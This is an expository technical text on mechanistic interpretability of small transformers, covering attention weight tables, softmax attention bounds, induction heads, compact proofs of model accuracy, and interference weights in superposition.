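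Most of the heads mainly do this sort of copying. Some of it results from how the tokenizer splits words. " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph", so some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Other entries, such as Israel … K → nes, are hard to understand without knowing that the Israeli parliament is called the Knesset.

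Elhage and colleagues mention several reasons for caution. An entry near zero doesn't show that the model lacks a behaviour, since another head may produce it. QK scores for different destinations are not comparable, because adding the same constant to every score from one destination leaves its attention weights unchanged. Large entries may also be irrelevant in practice, and Turner, Wu and Batson found that some large virtual weights never matter on real data.

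### Context length and the attention bound

Suppose the source token scores $a$ and each of the other $n-1$ tokens in the context scores at most $m$. Replacing all their scores by $m$ can only make the denominator of the softmax larger, so

$$A\;\ge\;\frac{e^a}{e^a+(n-1)e^m}=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{m-a}}.$$

This bound is sound, and no tighter one follows from $a$, $m$ and $n$ alone, because the two sides are equal when all the other tokens score exactly $m$. If the source token occurs several times, the bound holds for the combined attention to all its copies.

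| Score gap $a-m$ | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The table entries behind a skip-trigram don't change with context length, but the attention guaranteed by a gap of 3 drops from 69% to 2% as the context grows from 10 tokens to 1,000. Guaranteeing half of the attention in a context of $n$ tokens requires a gap of at least $\ln(n-1)$. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise reports that one relevant token needs an advantage on the order of $\log N$ in a context of $N$ tokens.

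Let $v$ be the source token's OV entry for some output, and $v_{\min}$ the smallest entry any token has for that output. If the source gets attention of at least $\alpha$, the head adds at least $\alpha v+(1-\alpha)v_{\min}$ to that output's logit. Suppose $v=5$ and $v_{\min}=-2$. With a gap of 3, the head provably raises the logit by at least 2.8 in a context of 10 tokens. At 1,000 tokens the lower bound is −1.9, so we can't tell from it whether the head raises or lowers the logit.

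The value of $m$ depends on the set of inputs. For a claim about all sequences of length $n$, $m$ is the highest score that any other vocabulary entry has with this destination. Unless the source token scores at least as high, the gap is negative, and a gap of −3 guarantees the source token about half a percent of the attention in a context of ten tokens. For ordinary text the relevant $m$ may be much lower, but using that value requires specifying which tokens can't occur. Gross and colleagues' proofs for a transformer that finds a maximum rely on score gaps of this kind.

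Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove a matching upper limit in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the scores of $n$ tokens all lie within $\delta$ of each other, no token gets more than $e^\delta/n$ of the attention. They also prove that a transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded scores, so the most attention any softmax head can give a single token must shrink toward zero as $n$ grows. They trained a head to pick out the largest of up to 16 items. It focused on the largest item at those sizes, but its attention spread across more items as they kept doubling the number of items.

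How soon this matters in a real model depends on the spread $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and measured an average spread of 5.69 across heads. At this length, a head with that spread can give any single token at most about 7% of its attention. The largest spread was 14.78, which puts the limit above 1, so it doesn't constrain that head. These spreads are measurements from one file, not bounds, but they suggest that a reading that assumes a head attends to one token will be wrong for many heads in long contexts.

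Theorists face the same restriction when they build transformers by hand. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) constructs weights for hard attention, where only the top-scoring tokens count. The correct symbol's logit then exceeds every other logit by at least 1. With softmax attention, the result holds only for inputs up to a certain length.

### Tokens that compete for attention

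Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. In the path expansion, the amount each earlier token adds to the next token's logit depends on the rest of the context, because adding a token lowers the attention that every other token gets.

Some tasks need this competition. Suppose the first token is A or B and the second is C or D, and the model should answer "yes" after AC and BD but "no" after AD and BC. Let $s$ be the logit of "yes" minus that of "no". If each token added a fixed amount, then

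$$s(AC)+s(BD)=s(AD)+s(BC),$$

although the left side has to be positive and the right side negative. Two attention heads in one layer can solve the task. The first attends to B whenever it is present and then adds nothing. In its absence, the head attends to C or D, with C raising "yes" and D raising "no". The second head has the same design with A in place of B and the two answers swapped. In the first head's tables, B has a high score and no effect on the output. A reader who searched for strong skip-trigrams would skip over it and wrongly conclude that C always raises "yes".

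Trained models contain this pattern as well. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and tried to predict from the weights when each feature fires. One first-layer feature fires at the end of web addresses of the form ":// … com". When "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature weakens. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and report such rules for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer.

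Running the model confirmed the effect. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained such a distractor, and the feature was weaker in them on average. Each copy of a distracting token added to the front of a text, up to four, lowered the activation further. People who work out a feature's meaning from its strongest examples tend to miss these rules, because those examples lack the distractor. Other features depend on how often a token occurs, such as one that gets stronger as "games" is repeated.

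About 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, though the fit is worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules had to separate a feature's 100 strongest examples from texts where it didn't fire at all. Choosing the rules with gradients from a small sample of data, instead of from weights alone, caught more of the firing cases with fewer rules, but with somewhat lower precision.

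### Bugs that the tables predict

For a single head, the effect of a source $a$ on an output $c$ at destination $b$ is an attention weight times an OV entry. In a simplified notation that leaves out the rest of the context, Elhage and colleagues write it as

$$f(a,b,c)=f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c).$$

No factor depends on both the destination token and the output token. So if one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". For example, if "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.6 and "at" gives it 0.5, and the OV entries of "keep" are 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay", the head contributes the wanted 2.4 to "keep … in mind" and 1.5 to "keep … at bay", but also an unwanted 1.8 to "keep … in bay" and 2.0 to "keep … at mind".

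Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs in the tables of their one-layer models. Reading weights is most useful in cases like this, where it predicts a mistake that few people would think to test for. Part of the prediction is also sound, because softmax weights are always positive. "Keep" therefore raises the logit of "bay" through this head in every context, by an amount that depends on the other tokens.

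It is less certain whether the full model makes the mistake. The direct path has an entry for the pair "in" and "bay", and a negative value there would offset the bug. Other heads can also help offset it. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* notes that one head's OV circuit cannot distinguish between skip-trigrams that share a source token, and that a model with more of these skip-trigrams than heads may spread them across several heads. A 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports significant evidence of such spreading in real language models. In those models, the tables of a single head would show only part of the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much the bugs reduced their models' performance.

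### A score for copying

Since the tables are too large to read through, Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether a head copies. Let $M$ be the head's OV table. If $Mv=\lambda v$ for a positive $\lambda$, then the combination of tokens $v$ raises the logits of that same combination. They therefore score a head by how far its eigenvalues lean positive, which one can express as

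$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}.$$

The score is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 when all are negative, and it should be near 0 for a random matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables.

They warn that the score proves nothing about individual tokens, and a vocabulary of two is enough to see why. Let

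$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-3\\2&4\end{pmatrix},$$

where columns stand for the token attended to and rows for the output. The trace is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2 and the score is a perfect 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 2. Attending to the second token raises its own logit by 4 and lowers the first token's by 3. Whichever token this head attends to, it promotes the second.

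The eigenvectors are $(3,-2)$ and $(1,-1)$, which point in almost the same direction. Both involve a negative amount of the second token, which no text can supply. This failure can't occur in a symmetric matrix, where all the diagonal entries are positive if all the eigenvalues are. OV tables are generally not symmetric, so their eigenvalues determine only the sum of the diagonal, and a positive sum means that tokens raise their own logits on average. Checking whether every token does so requires reading only the diagonal, which has one entry per vocabulary item. Showing that the head favours the copied token over all others also requires comparing each diagonal entry with the rest of its column.

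A table that shows copying for every token doesn't determine what the model will predict. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences such as "John Mary John", where the correct next token is the name that occurs only once. In a one-layer model with one head, every name raised its own logit and slightly lowered the others. But the head attended almost evenly to all the tokens, and the model gave each of the two names a probability of about one half.

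With two heads in that layer, the model got every sequence right. One head adds up the two candidate names, and the other mostly suppresses the repeated one. Bigram and skip-gram rules fail at this task only if they ignore position, though Adhikari presents it as beyond such models. A rule that uses position can solve these rigid sequences with fixed amounts, adding 1 for each name in the first two places and subtracting one half for the name in the third. Much of the solution therefore depends on position terms, which the token tables omit, and accuracy fell to about 70% when Adhikari trained the model without position embeddings.

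### What a second layer changes

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads receive the embeddings plus everything the first layer has added. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, in which a first-layer head's output enters a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). V-composition changes the algebra little, since two heads in a row act like one virtual head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, where $W_{OV}$ is short for $W_OW_V$. Q- and K-composition affect weight readings more, because the attention score between two positions then depends on what the first layer moved there, and no table indexed by two tokens can contain that score.

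The best-known product of composition is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" has occurred before and its first piece "D" now comes up again, the head attends to the piece that followed last time and raises its logit. A first-layer head copies information about each token one position forward. The second-layer head then matches the present token against that information, so it attends to the position just after the earlier occurrence. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens normally go together, so the heads also worked on random tokens repeated in the same order. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies a separately trained two-layer model with the same arrangement, two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

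Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer needs a size at least proportional to the length of the input to solve this task. They define size as the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. Their proof uses a sequence of arbitrary bits with a marker in front of the one to retrieve. In one layer, the bits affect a head's output at the last position only through a weighted average and a total weight, and both are the same wherever the marker is. These numbers must therefore encode every bit. With two layers, a size that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer construction to heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

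Elhage and colleagues tested which heads compose by multiplying the matrices of each pair and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. They first reported that only one first-layer head composed substantially with the second layer. However, a bug had made their software compute a different quantity. The corrected figures show that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The kind of composition that matters also varies with the task. Elhage and colleagues' induction heads rely on K-composition, but in a two-layer model that Adhikari trained on the name task, accuracy dropped by about 100% without Q-composition, 93% without V-composition and 27% without K-composition.

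The path expansion remains exact with more layers, but the number of paths grows exponentially. In each layer, a path either passes through one of the $H$ heads or skips the layer, so $L$ layers give $(1+H)^L$ paths to the logits. With 12 heads per layer, that is 13 paths for one layer and 169 for two. The score of each second-layer head also splits into 169 terms, because the query and the key can each come by 13 routes. Elhage and colleagues set aside the virtual heads in their two-layer model after an ablation showed that these heads had little effect on the loss, so even with two layers, their reading of the weights relied on running the model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its attention layers alone give $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths.

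## A proof of accuracy for a transformer that finds the maximum

In a one-layer attention-only transformer with a vocabulary of 64 tokens instead of 50,000, each table has 4,096 entries, few enough for a program to check every one. Gross and colleagues used models of this size to test whether a reading of the tables can be turned into a proof about the whole network.

The study uses 151 transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differ only in their random seed. Each has one attention head, a residual stream of width 32 and learned position embeddings, but no MLP, LayerNorm or bias terms. Its answer is the token with the highest logit at the last position. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Training used fewer than 2.5% of them, and the models are right on 99.92% of all inputs on average.

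That accuracy comes from running every model on every input, which is already a proof, but a long one that takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations per model. For sequences of 20 numbers, the same check would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. A compact proof needs far fewer operations because it uses knowledge of how the model works.

### What the weights show

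The path expansion splits these models into a table of attention scores, an OV table, a direct path and some terms for position. Gross and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the pattern in the score table. This method writes a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, each made from one row pattern and one column pattern, with a singular value that measures its size. A matrix that needs only one such term has rank one.

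The score table has almost rank one, since its largest singular value averages 7,800 and the next only 13. Its main component is nearly constant across query tokens and rises steadily across attended tokens, so the score depends almost entirely on the number attended to and increases by about 1.24 when that number goes up by one. After the softmax, each number therefore gets 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

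The OV table shows that the attention head copies numbers above about 6. Attending to one of these numbers raises its own logit more than any other, and by about 22 more than the average. Copying fails for the smallest numbers, but this matters only when all four inputs are tiny, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The position terms and the direct path are small. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent scores to zero, average accuracy rose only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

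The models therefore attend most to the largest number and copy it. This account doesn't settle whether they answer correctly when other numbers are close to the maximum. If the maximum is 40 and the other three numbers are at most 36, the softmax bound from the one-layer models guarantees that 40 gets about 98% of the attention. If the others are all 39, the bound guarantees only 53%, and whether the model still outputs 40 depends on what the head writes when it attends to 39.

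### From a reading to a theorem

The theorem to prove has the form

$$\Pr_t\bigl[M(t)=\max(t)\bigr]\;\ge\;b,$$

where $M$ is one particular trained model and $t$ is a sequence drawn uniformly from all $64^4$. The same template works for other measures of performance and other input distributions.

The proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's accuracy. Running $C$ on a trained model then gives $b$ and completes the certificate.

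The reading of the weights affects only the design of $C$. The program measures how far the scores depart from the pattern of rising with token size, and allows for the departure. One that assumed the pattern would be unsound, because some model might break it. On a model that works in some other way, $C$ returns a low number, possibly zero, but that number is still a valid lower bound on the model's accuracy.

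To allow for the departures, Gross and colleagues use a method they call pessimal ablation. In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace part of a network with zero or its average to see whether that part matters. In a pessimal ablation, they use whichever value is worst for the claim they want to prove. For example, the position terms are negligible according to the reading, but the proof assigns them their most damaging values. If the right answer still scores highest, the terms' actual values can't have changed the answer.

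Like many verification algorithms, the proofs ignore floating-point rounding. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to be able to account for it, but they left this for future work.

### Reducing millions of sequences to triples

The first large saving comes from a property of weighted averages. Fix a wrong answer $c$, and let $v_t$ be the OV entry of token $t$ for $c$ minus its entry for the correct answer. The head's contribution to the lead of $c$ over the correct answer is

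$$s=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,v_{t_i}}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the exponential of the attention score at position $i$. Now hold the maximum and the last token fixed, and suppose the $n$ other places contain $p$ copies of a token $x$ and $n-p$ copies of a token $y$. If we ignore position for the moment,

$$s(p)=\frac{A+p\,w_xv_x+(n-p)\,w_yv_y}{B+p\,w_x+(n-p)\,w_y},$$

with $A$ and $B$ collecting the contributions of the fixed tokens. The numerator and the denominator are both linear in $p$, and the denominator is positive. A ratio of this kind moves in only one direction as $p$ grows, so its largest value occurs at $p=0$ or $p=n$, where all the free places hold the same token. With three or more different tokens in the free places, the argument merges them two at a time.

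The worst case for the model is therefore always a pure sequence, which contains the maximum, the last token and at most one other token. For example, if the model correctly answers 50 on both [17, 50, 17, 8] and [23, 50, 23, 8], it also answers 50 on [17, 50, 23, 8]. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this result that covers the effect of position on the scores, and they use the worst case for the position terms in the output.

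So it is enough to check at most $64^3$ triples of tokens, together with the number of copies of each. For every maximum and last token, the program finds a set of other tokens that are safe and counts all the sequences it can build from them. It treats every other sequence as an error, even though the model gets most of them right. The proven accuracy is 95.3% on average. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer than brute force.

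This cubic proof also guarantees a correct answer on every sequence in the groups it certifies, even if an adversary chooses the inputs from those groups. It extends to longer sequences because the number of triples doesn't grow with length. On further sets of models, it proved average accuracies of 94.1% for sequences of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes.

### Avoiding the triples

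A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give 125 trillion triples. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that never loop over three tokens at once. Such proofs must combine separate worst cases, and unless this is done carefully, the bound on accuracy falls close to zero.

The reading suggests that separate worst cases do little harm when the maximum is well above every other number. In the model examined most closely, full attention to a single number can shift one logit relative to another by about 43. A number one step below the maximum gets less than a third of the maximum's attention, so its effect can still be around 13. Four steps below, the effect is about 0.3, so it hardly matters which number it is. The sub-cubic proofs therefore require a gap, usually of one to five steps, between the maximum and every other number, and assume the worst OV entries among all the numbers below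 the gap. They count sequences with a closer runner-up as errors, about 6.9% of all sequences in that model.

Another loss comes from adding quantities that depend on a shared token. Suppose we want the smallest value of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$ without looping over all three variables. Minimising the two functions separately is sound, but it allows a different $y$ in each, much as interval arithmetic forgets that both terms in $x-x$ are the same. Here is a small invented case:

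| | $f$ at the two values of $x$ | $g$ at the two values of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y=1$ | 10 and 11 | −10 and −9 |
| $y=2$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The true minimum of the sum is 0, whichever $y$ we choose. Minimizing $f$ and $g$ separately gives 0 and −10, so the bound is −10. The "mean+diff" trick first averages $f$ over $x$, which gives 10.5 for $y=1$ and 0.5 for $y=2$. Adding these averages to $g$ gives a minimum of 0.5. The values of $f$ never fall more than 0.5 below their average, so the bound is $0.5-0.5=0$, which is exact here. The trick works well when $f$ depends much more on $y$ than on $x$. The reading shows which parts of the model have this property, but the bound is sound even for parts that lack it.

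Some of the proofs go further and replace the score table, the direct path or both by low-rank approximations with a bound on the remainder. The quadratic proofs also avoid multiplying out the score matrices when they bound that remainder. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all. The main ones gave these averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
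| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank scores | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank scores and direct path | 0.610 | $2^{21}$ |
| Quadratic scores | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ |
| Quadratic scores and direct path | 0.283 | $2^{21}$ |

None of these bounds is vacuous, since a model that always answered 63 would be right only 6% of the time. But at this size, the proofs in the last five rows save no arithmetic over the plain sub-cubic proof. Their arithmetic would grow more slowly with model size, though this advantage is incomplete because every proof still multiplies out the OV table. A copying table resembles the identity matrix, which has no good rank-one approximation, and Gross and colleagues found no description of how the models copy that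 would need less arithmetic.

### Why a better fit gives a tighter bound

A low-rank proof computes the main pattern exactly and assumes the worst case for the remainder. A smaller remainder can divert less attention from the maximum, so the proof can certify more sequences. The 151 score tables vary in how close they are to rank one, so Gross and colleagues could test this with the type of proof held fixed. For one family of proofs, the accuracy bound was about two percentage points higher for each increase of 100 in the ratio between the first two singular values. The ratio accounted for about 40% of the variation in the bound between models.

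Comparing proofs of the same type is a better test of whether a reading is accurate than comparing proofs of different types. In the table of results, the proofs that rely most on the reading have the lowest bounds, but they also discard the most detail. Unless a reading compresses the model perfectly, a proof that relies on it more must assume the worst about more of what the reading leaves out.

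### Errors that compound

The hardest part is bounding the remainder without computing it. The score table is the product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and the key-side embeddings. Gross and colleagues removed the leading patterns from each matrix and computed their contribution exactly. This left four small remainders, which look like random noise and whose product still needs a bound.

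Only differences within a row of this product can change the attention weights. On the scale of the table, one step in token size is worth about 7. The largest difference within a row of the product is about 2, so the error is equivalent to less than a third of a step. But finding that out requires multiplying the matrices, and methods that avoid some or all of this work give much larger numbers:

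| How to bound the largest difference | Result | Equivalent steps in token size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and look | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| Largest singular values of the four, multiplied | 47 | 7 |
| Row-difference rule through all four (one model) | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes of the four, multiplied | 2,670 | 380 |

The overall size here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It takes little compute, but the resulting bound is useless because it allows an error of 380 steps, while the whole vocabulary spans only 63. An error that large could put the tokens in any order.

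The row-difference rule does for differences what interval bounds do for values, and it loses cancellations in the same way. For a row vector $a$ and a matrix $B$,

$$\max_{i,j}\bigl[(aB)_i-(aB)_j\bigr]\;\le\;\sum_k|a_k|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

Applying the rule through all four matrices gives the 97 in the table. The quadratic proofs with accuracies near 30% use the rule this way. When Gross and colleagues multiplied some of the matrices first, the rule gave 5.7, which is less than one step, and the accuracy bounds stayed above 60%.

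The bounds that take little compute all assume that the worst direction of one remainder aligns with the worst direction of the next, which isn't true in the trained models. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up across a network. Without such an explanation, a proof has to either multiply the matrices in full or assume the worst case. These models have four matrices in a single layer, and every further layer would add more factors to the product.

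### Proofs for group operations

Proofs of this kind can also help to judge between rival readings. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer that take two permutations of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that such networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations. Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the networks sort permutations into subsets called cosets.

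Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points from a small set that the permutations rearrange among themselves. In their main example, the set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. If a network followed this pattern exactly, the logit of a candidate answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the correct one. A single run would then give the margin of the correct answer for all 14,400 pairs.

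Real networks follow the pattern only approximately, so the verifier builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. It computes this network's margin, then bounds how far the real logits can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin exceeds this bound. As with the maximum-finding models, a wrong description of the network can only lower the accuracy bound. Otherwise, as Wu and colleagues point out, the description could just be a claim of high accuracy.

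They trained 100 networks, all with essentially perfect accuracy. The proven bound on accuracy averaged 50.4%, but about half the networks had bounds close to 100% and most of the others had 0%. Many of the failures were networks that departed from the reading, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55% of networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

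The verifier built from the coset reading proved a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. A tight bound would have been strong evidence for the reading, but this vacuous one is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because it may result from a clumsy proof. The reading's observations about individual neurons are correct, but they leave many weights unconstrained, and the verifier gives these their worst values. Wu and colleagues concede that some of these choices may have been harsher than necessary. Experiments on the running network have the opposite weakness, since they can appear to support a wrong reading. The interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset reading gave similar results on a network that cannot work by cosets.

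### Modular addition with an MLP

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes transformers with an MLP, which the maximum-finding models lack. These transformers add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, as on a 59-hour clock. Attention is fixed at one half for each number, so the only nonlinear step is a layer of 512 ReLU neurons.

Earlier research had shown that such networks represent numbers as angles, at a few frequencies $k$. The MLP receives the angle $k(a+b)/2$ and has to double it, but nobody had explained how it does so. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron shifts the incoming angle by its own phase $\phi_i$, and that its output weights have almost exactly twice that phase. The sum over neurons then approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle under the curve:

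$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{relu}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

This turns a question about 512 nonlinear neurons into one about how well rectangles approximate a curve. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear half, which they can compute directly, and an absolute-value half. The curve for the absolute-value half has a slope of at most 2, so a rectangle with the curve's height at $\phi_i$ is off by at most $2|x-\phi_i|$ at a point $x$. Adding up these errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once.

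For the four frequencies of Yip and colleagues' main model, the bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. The bound is loose because it doesn't allow for the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancelling. They call any bound below 100% non-vacuous, but 85% is a fairer comparison because a naive bound already achieves it. In 100 of the 151 models they trained, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. The integral was a good approximation in 82% of cases from these 100 models, and the median bound in those cases was 40%.

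These percentages concern only one part of the MLP's output and are not accuracies. The integral predicts that the logits shrink almost to zero for some values of $a-b$, but a formula without this shrinkage fits the logits better. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second frequency that the integral leaves out but the models rely on. Each neuron has this weaker frequency, at twice its main one, and it favours the correct answer in exactly the cases where the main frequency fails.

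### Scaling the method

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science. They rated compact proofs as promising because the tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. But they noted that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where features overlap and add more noise.

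They also listed a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, with the aim of scaling up compact proofs. The idea resembles certified training, which changes a network's weights until they are easy to bound. Any guarantee obtained this way would apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

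Gross and colleagues suggest that giving up worst-case guarantees may be a way to overcome compounding errors. They point to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose heuristic estimates. A heuristic estimate treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and is then revised. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on maximum-finding models.

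The four remainders show how much this can gain. Their overall sizes average 9.9, 4.4, 4.4 and 9.9, and multiplying these gives a sound bound of about 1,890 on the overall size of their product. Suppose instead that the entries are unrelated random numbers with mean zero. Positive and negative terms then mostly cancel, and each of the three multiplications shrinks the expected size by a factor of about $\sqrt{32}$, because each entry is a sum of 32 terms. The estimate is

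$$\frac{1{,}890}{32^{3/2}}\approx 10.$$

The true average is 13.1. The guarantee and the estimate use the same four numbers, but the guarantee is more than a hundred times too large, while the estimate is off by about a fifth.

But the estimate is too low, so using it as an upper bound would be unsound. The remainders are evidently slightly related, as we would expect, because training adjusts all four matrices together. The estimate would still be 10 for a model whose remainders lined up far more closely. With a sound bound, we can trust each step without examining the next, but a heuristic estimate can be wrong by any amount if we overlook a connection.

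A later paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, compares two ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling, using small transformers. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects the estimate for having searched. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's logits and extrapolates it. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation. Both require running the model, so neither is a weight reading, and neither guarantees that the true probability is below the estimate.

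## Large weights that do not matter in a one-layer language model

In the maximum-finding models, a program could use every entry of every table. A language model's tables have millions of entries, so a reader usually starts with the largest, assuming they matter most. Turner, Wu and Batson tested this assumption in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* and found that some of the largest entries matched what the model does, while others had almost no effect on real text. The entries with little effect seem to arise because thousands of connections share one narrow residual stream.

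### Superposition in features and in weights

Networks often represent more features than their layers have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so measuring one feature picks up a little of the others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write this as

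$$v_j^T h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^Tv_i),$$

where $h$ is the layer's vector, and $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and the direction of feature $i$. The sum on the right is interference. On ordinary inputs it stays small because most features are inactive.

The weights between features overlap in the same way. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. If $n$ features connect to $n$ others through a stream with $d$ dimensions, the table of $n^2$ virtual weights is the product of an $n\times d$ matrix and a $d\times n$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d$. With 4,096 tokens and a stream of width 256, the direct path's table has 16.8 million entries, but about two million numbers determine all of them. Training therefore can't set each entry separately. When it strengthens a useful connection, it also changes others that serve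 no purpose, which are called interference weights.

Suppose a network represents five features in two dimensions and only has to copy each feature to its own output. The ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else, but no matrix of rank two can match them. If the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 from a feature to itself, 0.31 to each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the other two. When only one feature is active, subtracting 0.31 before a ReLU makes every other output 0, and the active feature's own output is 0.69 at full strength. Deleting the weights of 0.31 would not change any of these outputs.

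When features 2 and 5, the two neighbours of feature 1, are active together, output 1 becomes $0.31+0.31-0.31=0.31$. Outputs 2 and 5 each receive $1-0.81-0.31$, which is negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The output therefore shows only feature 1, which was not active in the input. Olah and colleagues observed this pentagon arrangement in fully trained toy models, although features in those models sometimes occur together.

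### Two definitions of an interference weight

Their simplest toy model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{relu}(W^Th+b).$$

The model's virtual weights are the entries of $U=W^TW$, and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. When Olah and colleagues trained the model twice from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

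In this model, useful weights and interference weights differ mostly in size, so ignoring small weights would nearly solve the problem. A second toy model is closer to what researchers had seen in language models. It has 128 features in 16 dimensions and has to imitate $y=\mathrm{relu}(Ax+v)$ for a known sparse matrix $A$. Its useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, so a size cutoff would not separate them.

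Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference:

- **Distance from an ideal weight.** The ideal weight is the one a connection would have if it didn't have to share the narrow layer. Interference is the observed weight minus the ideal one.
- **Effect on the loss.** The loss measures the model's average error. A weight is interference if deleting it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

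The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a connection should have weight 1 but has weight 0.7. Under the first definition, interference contributes −0.3. Under the second, the whole 0.7 is real if deleting it makes the model worse.

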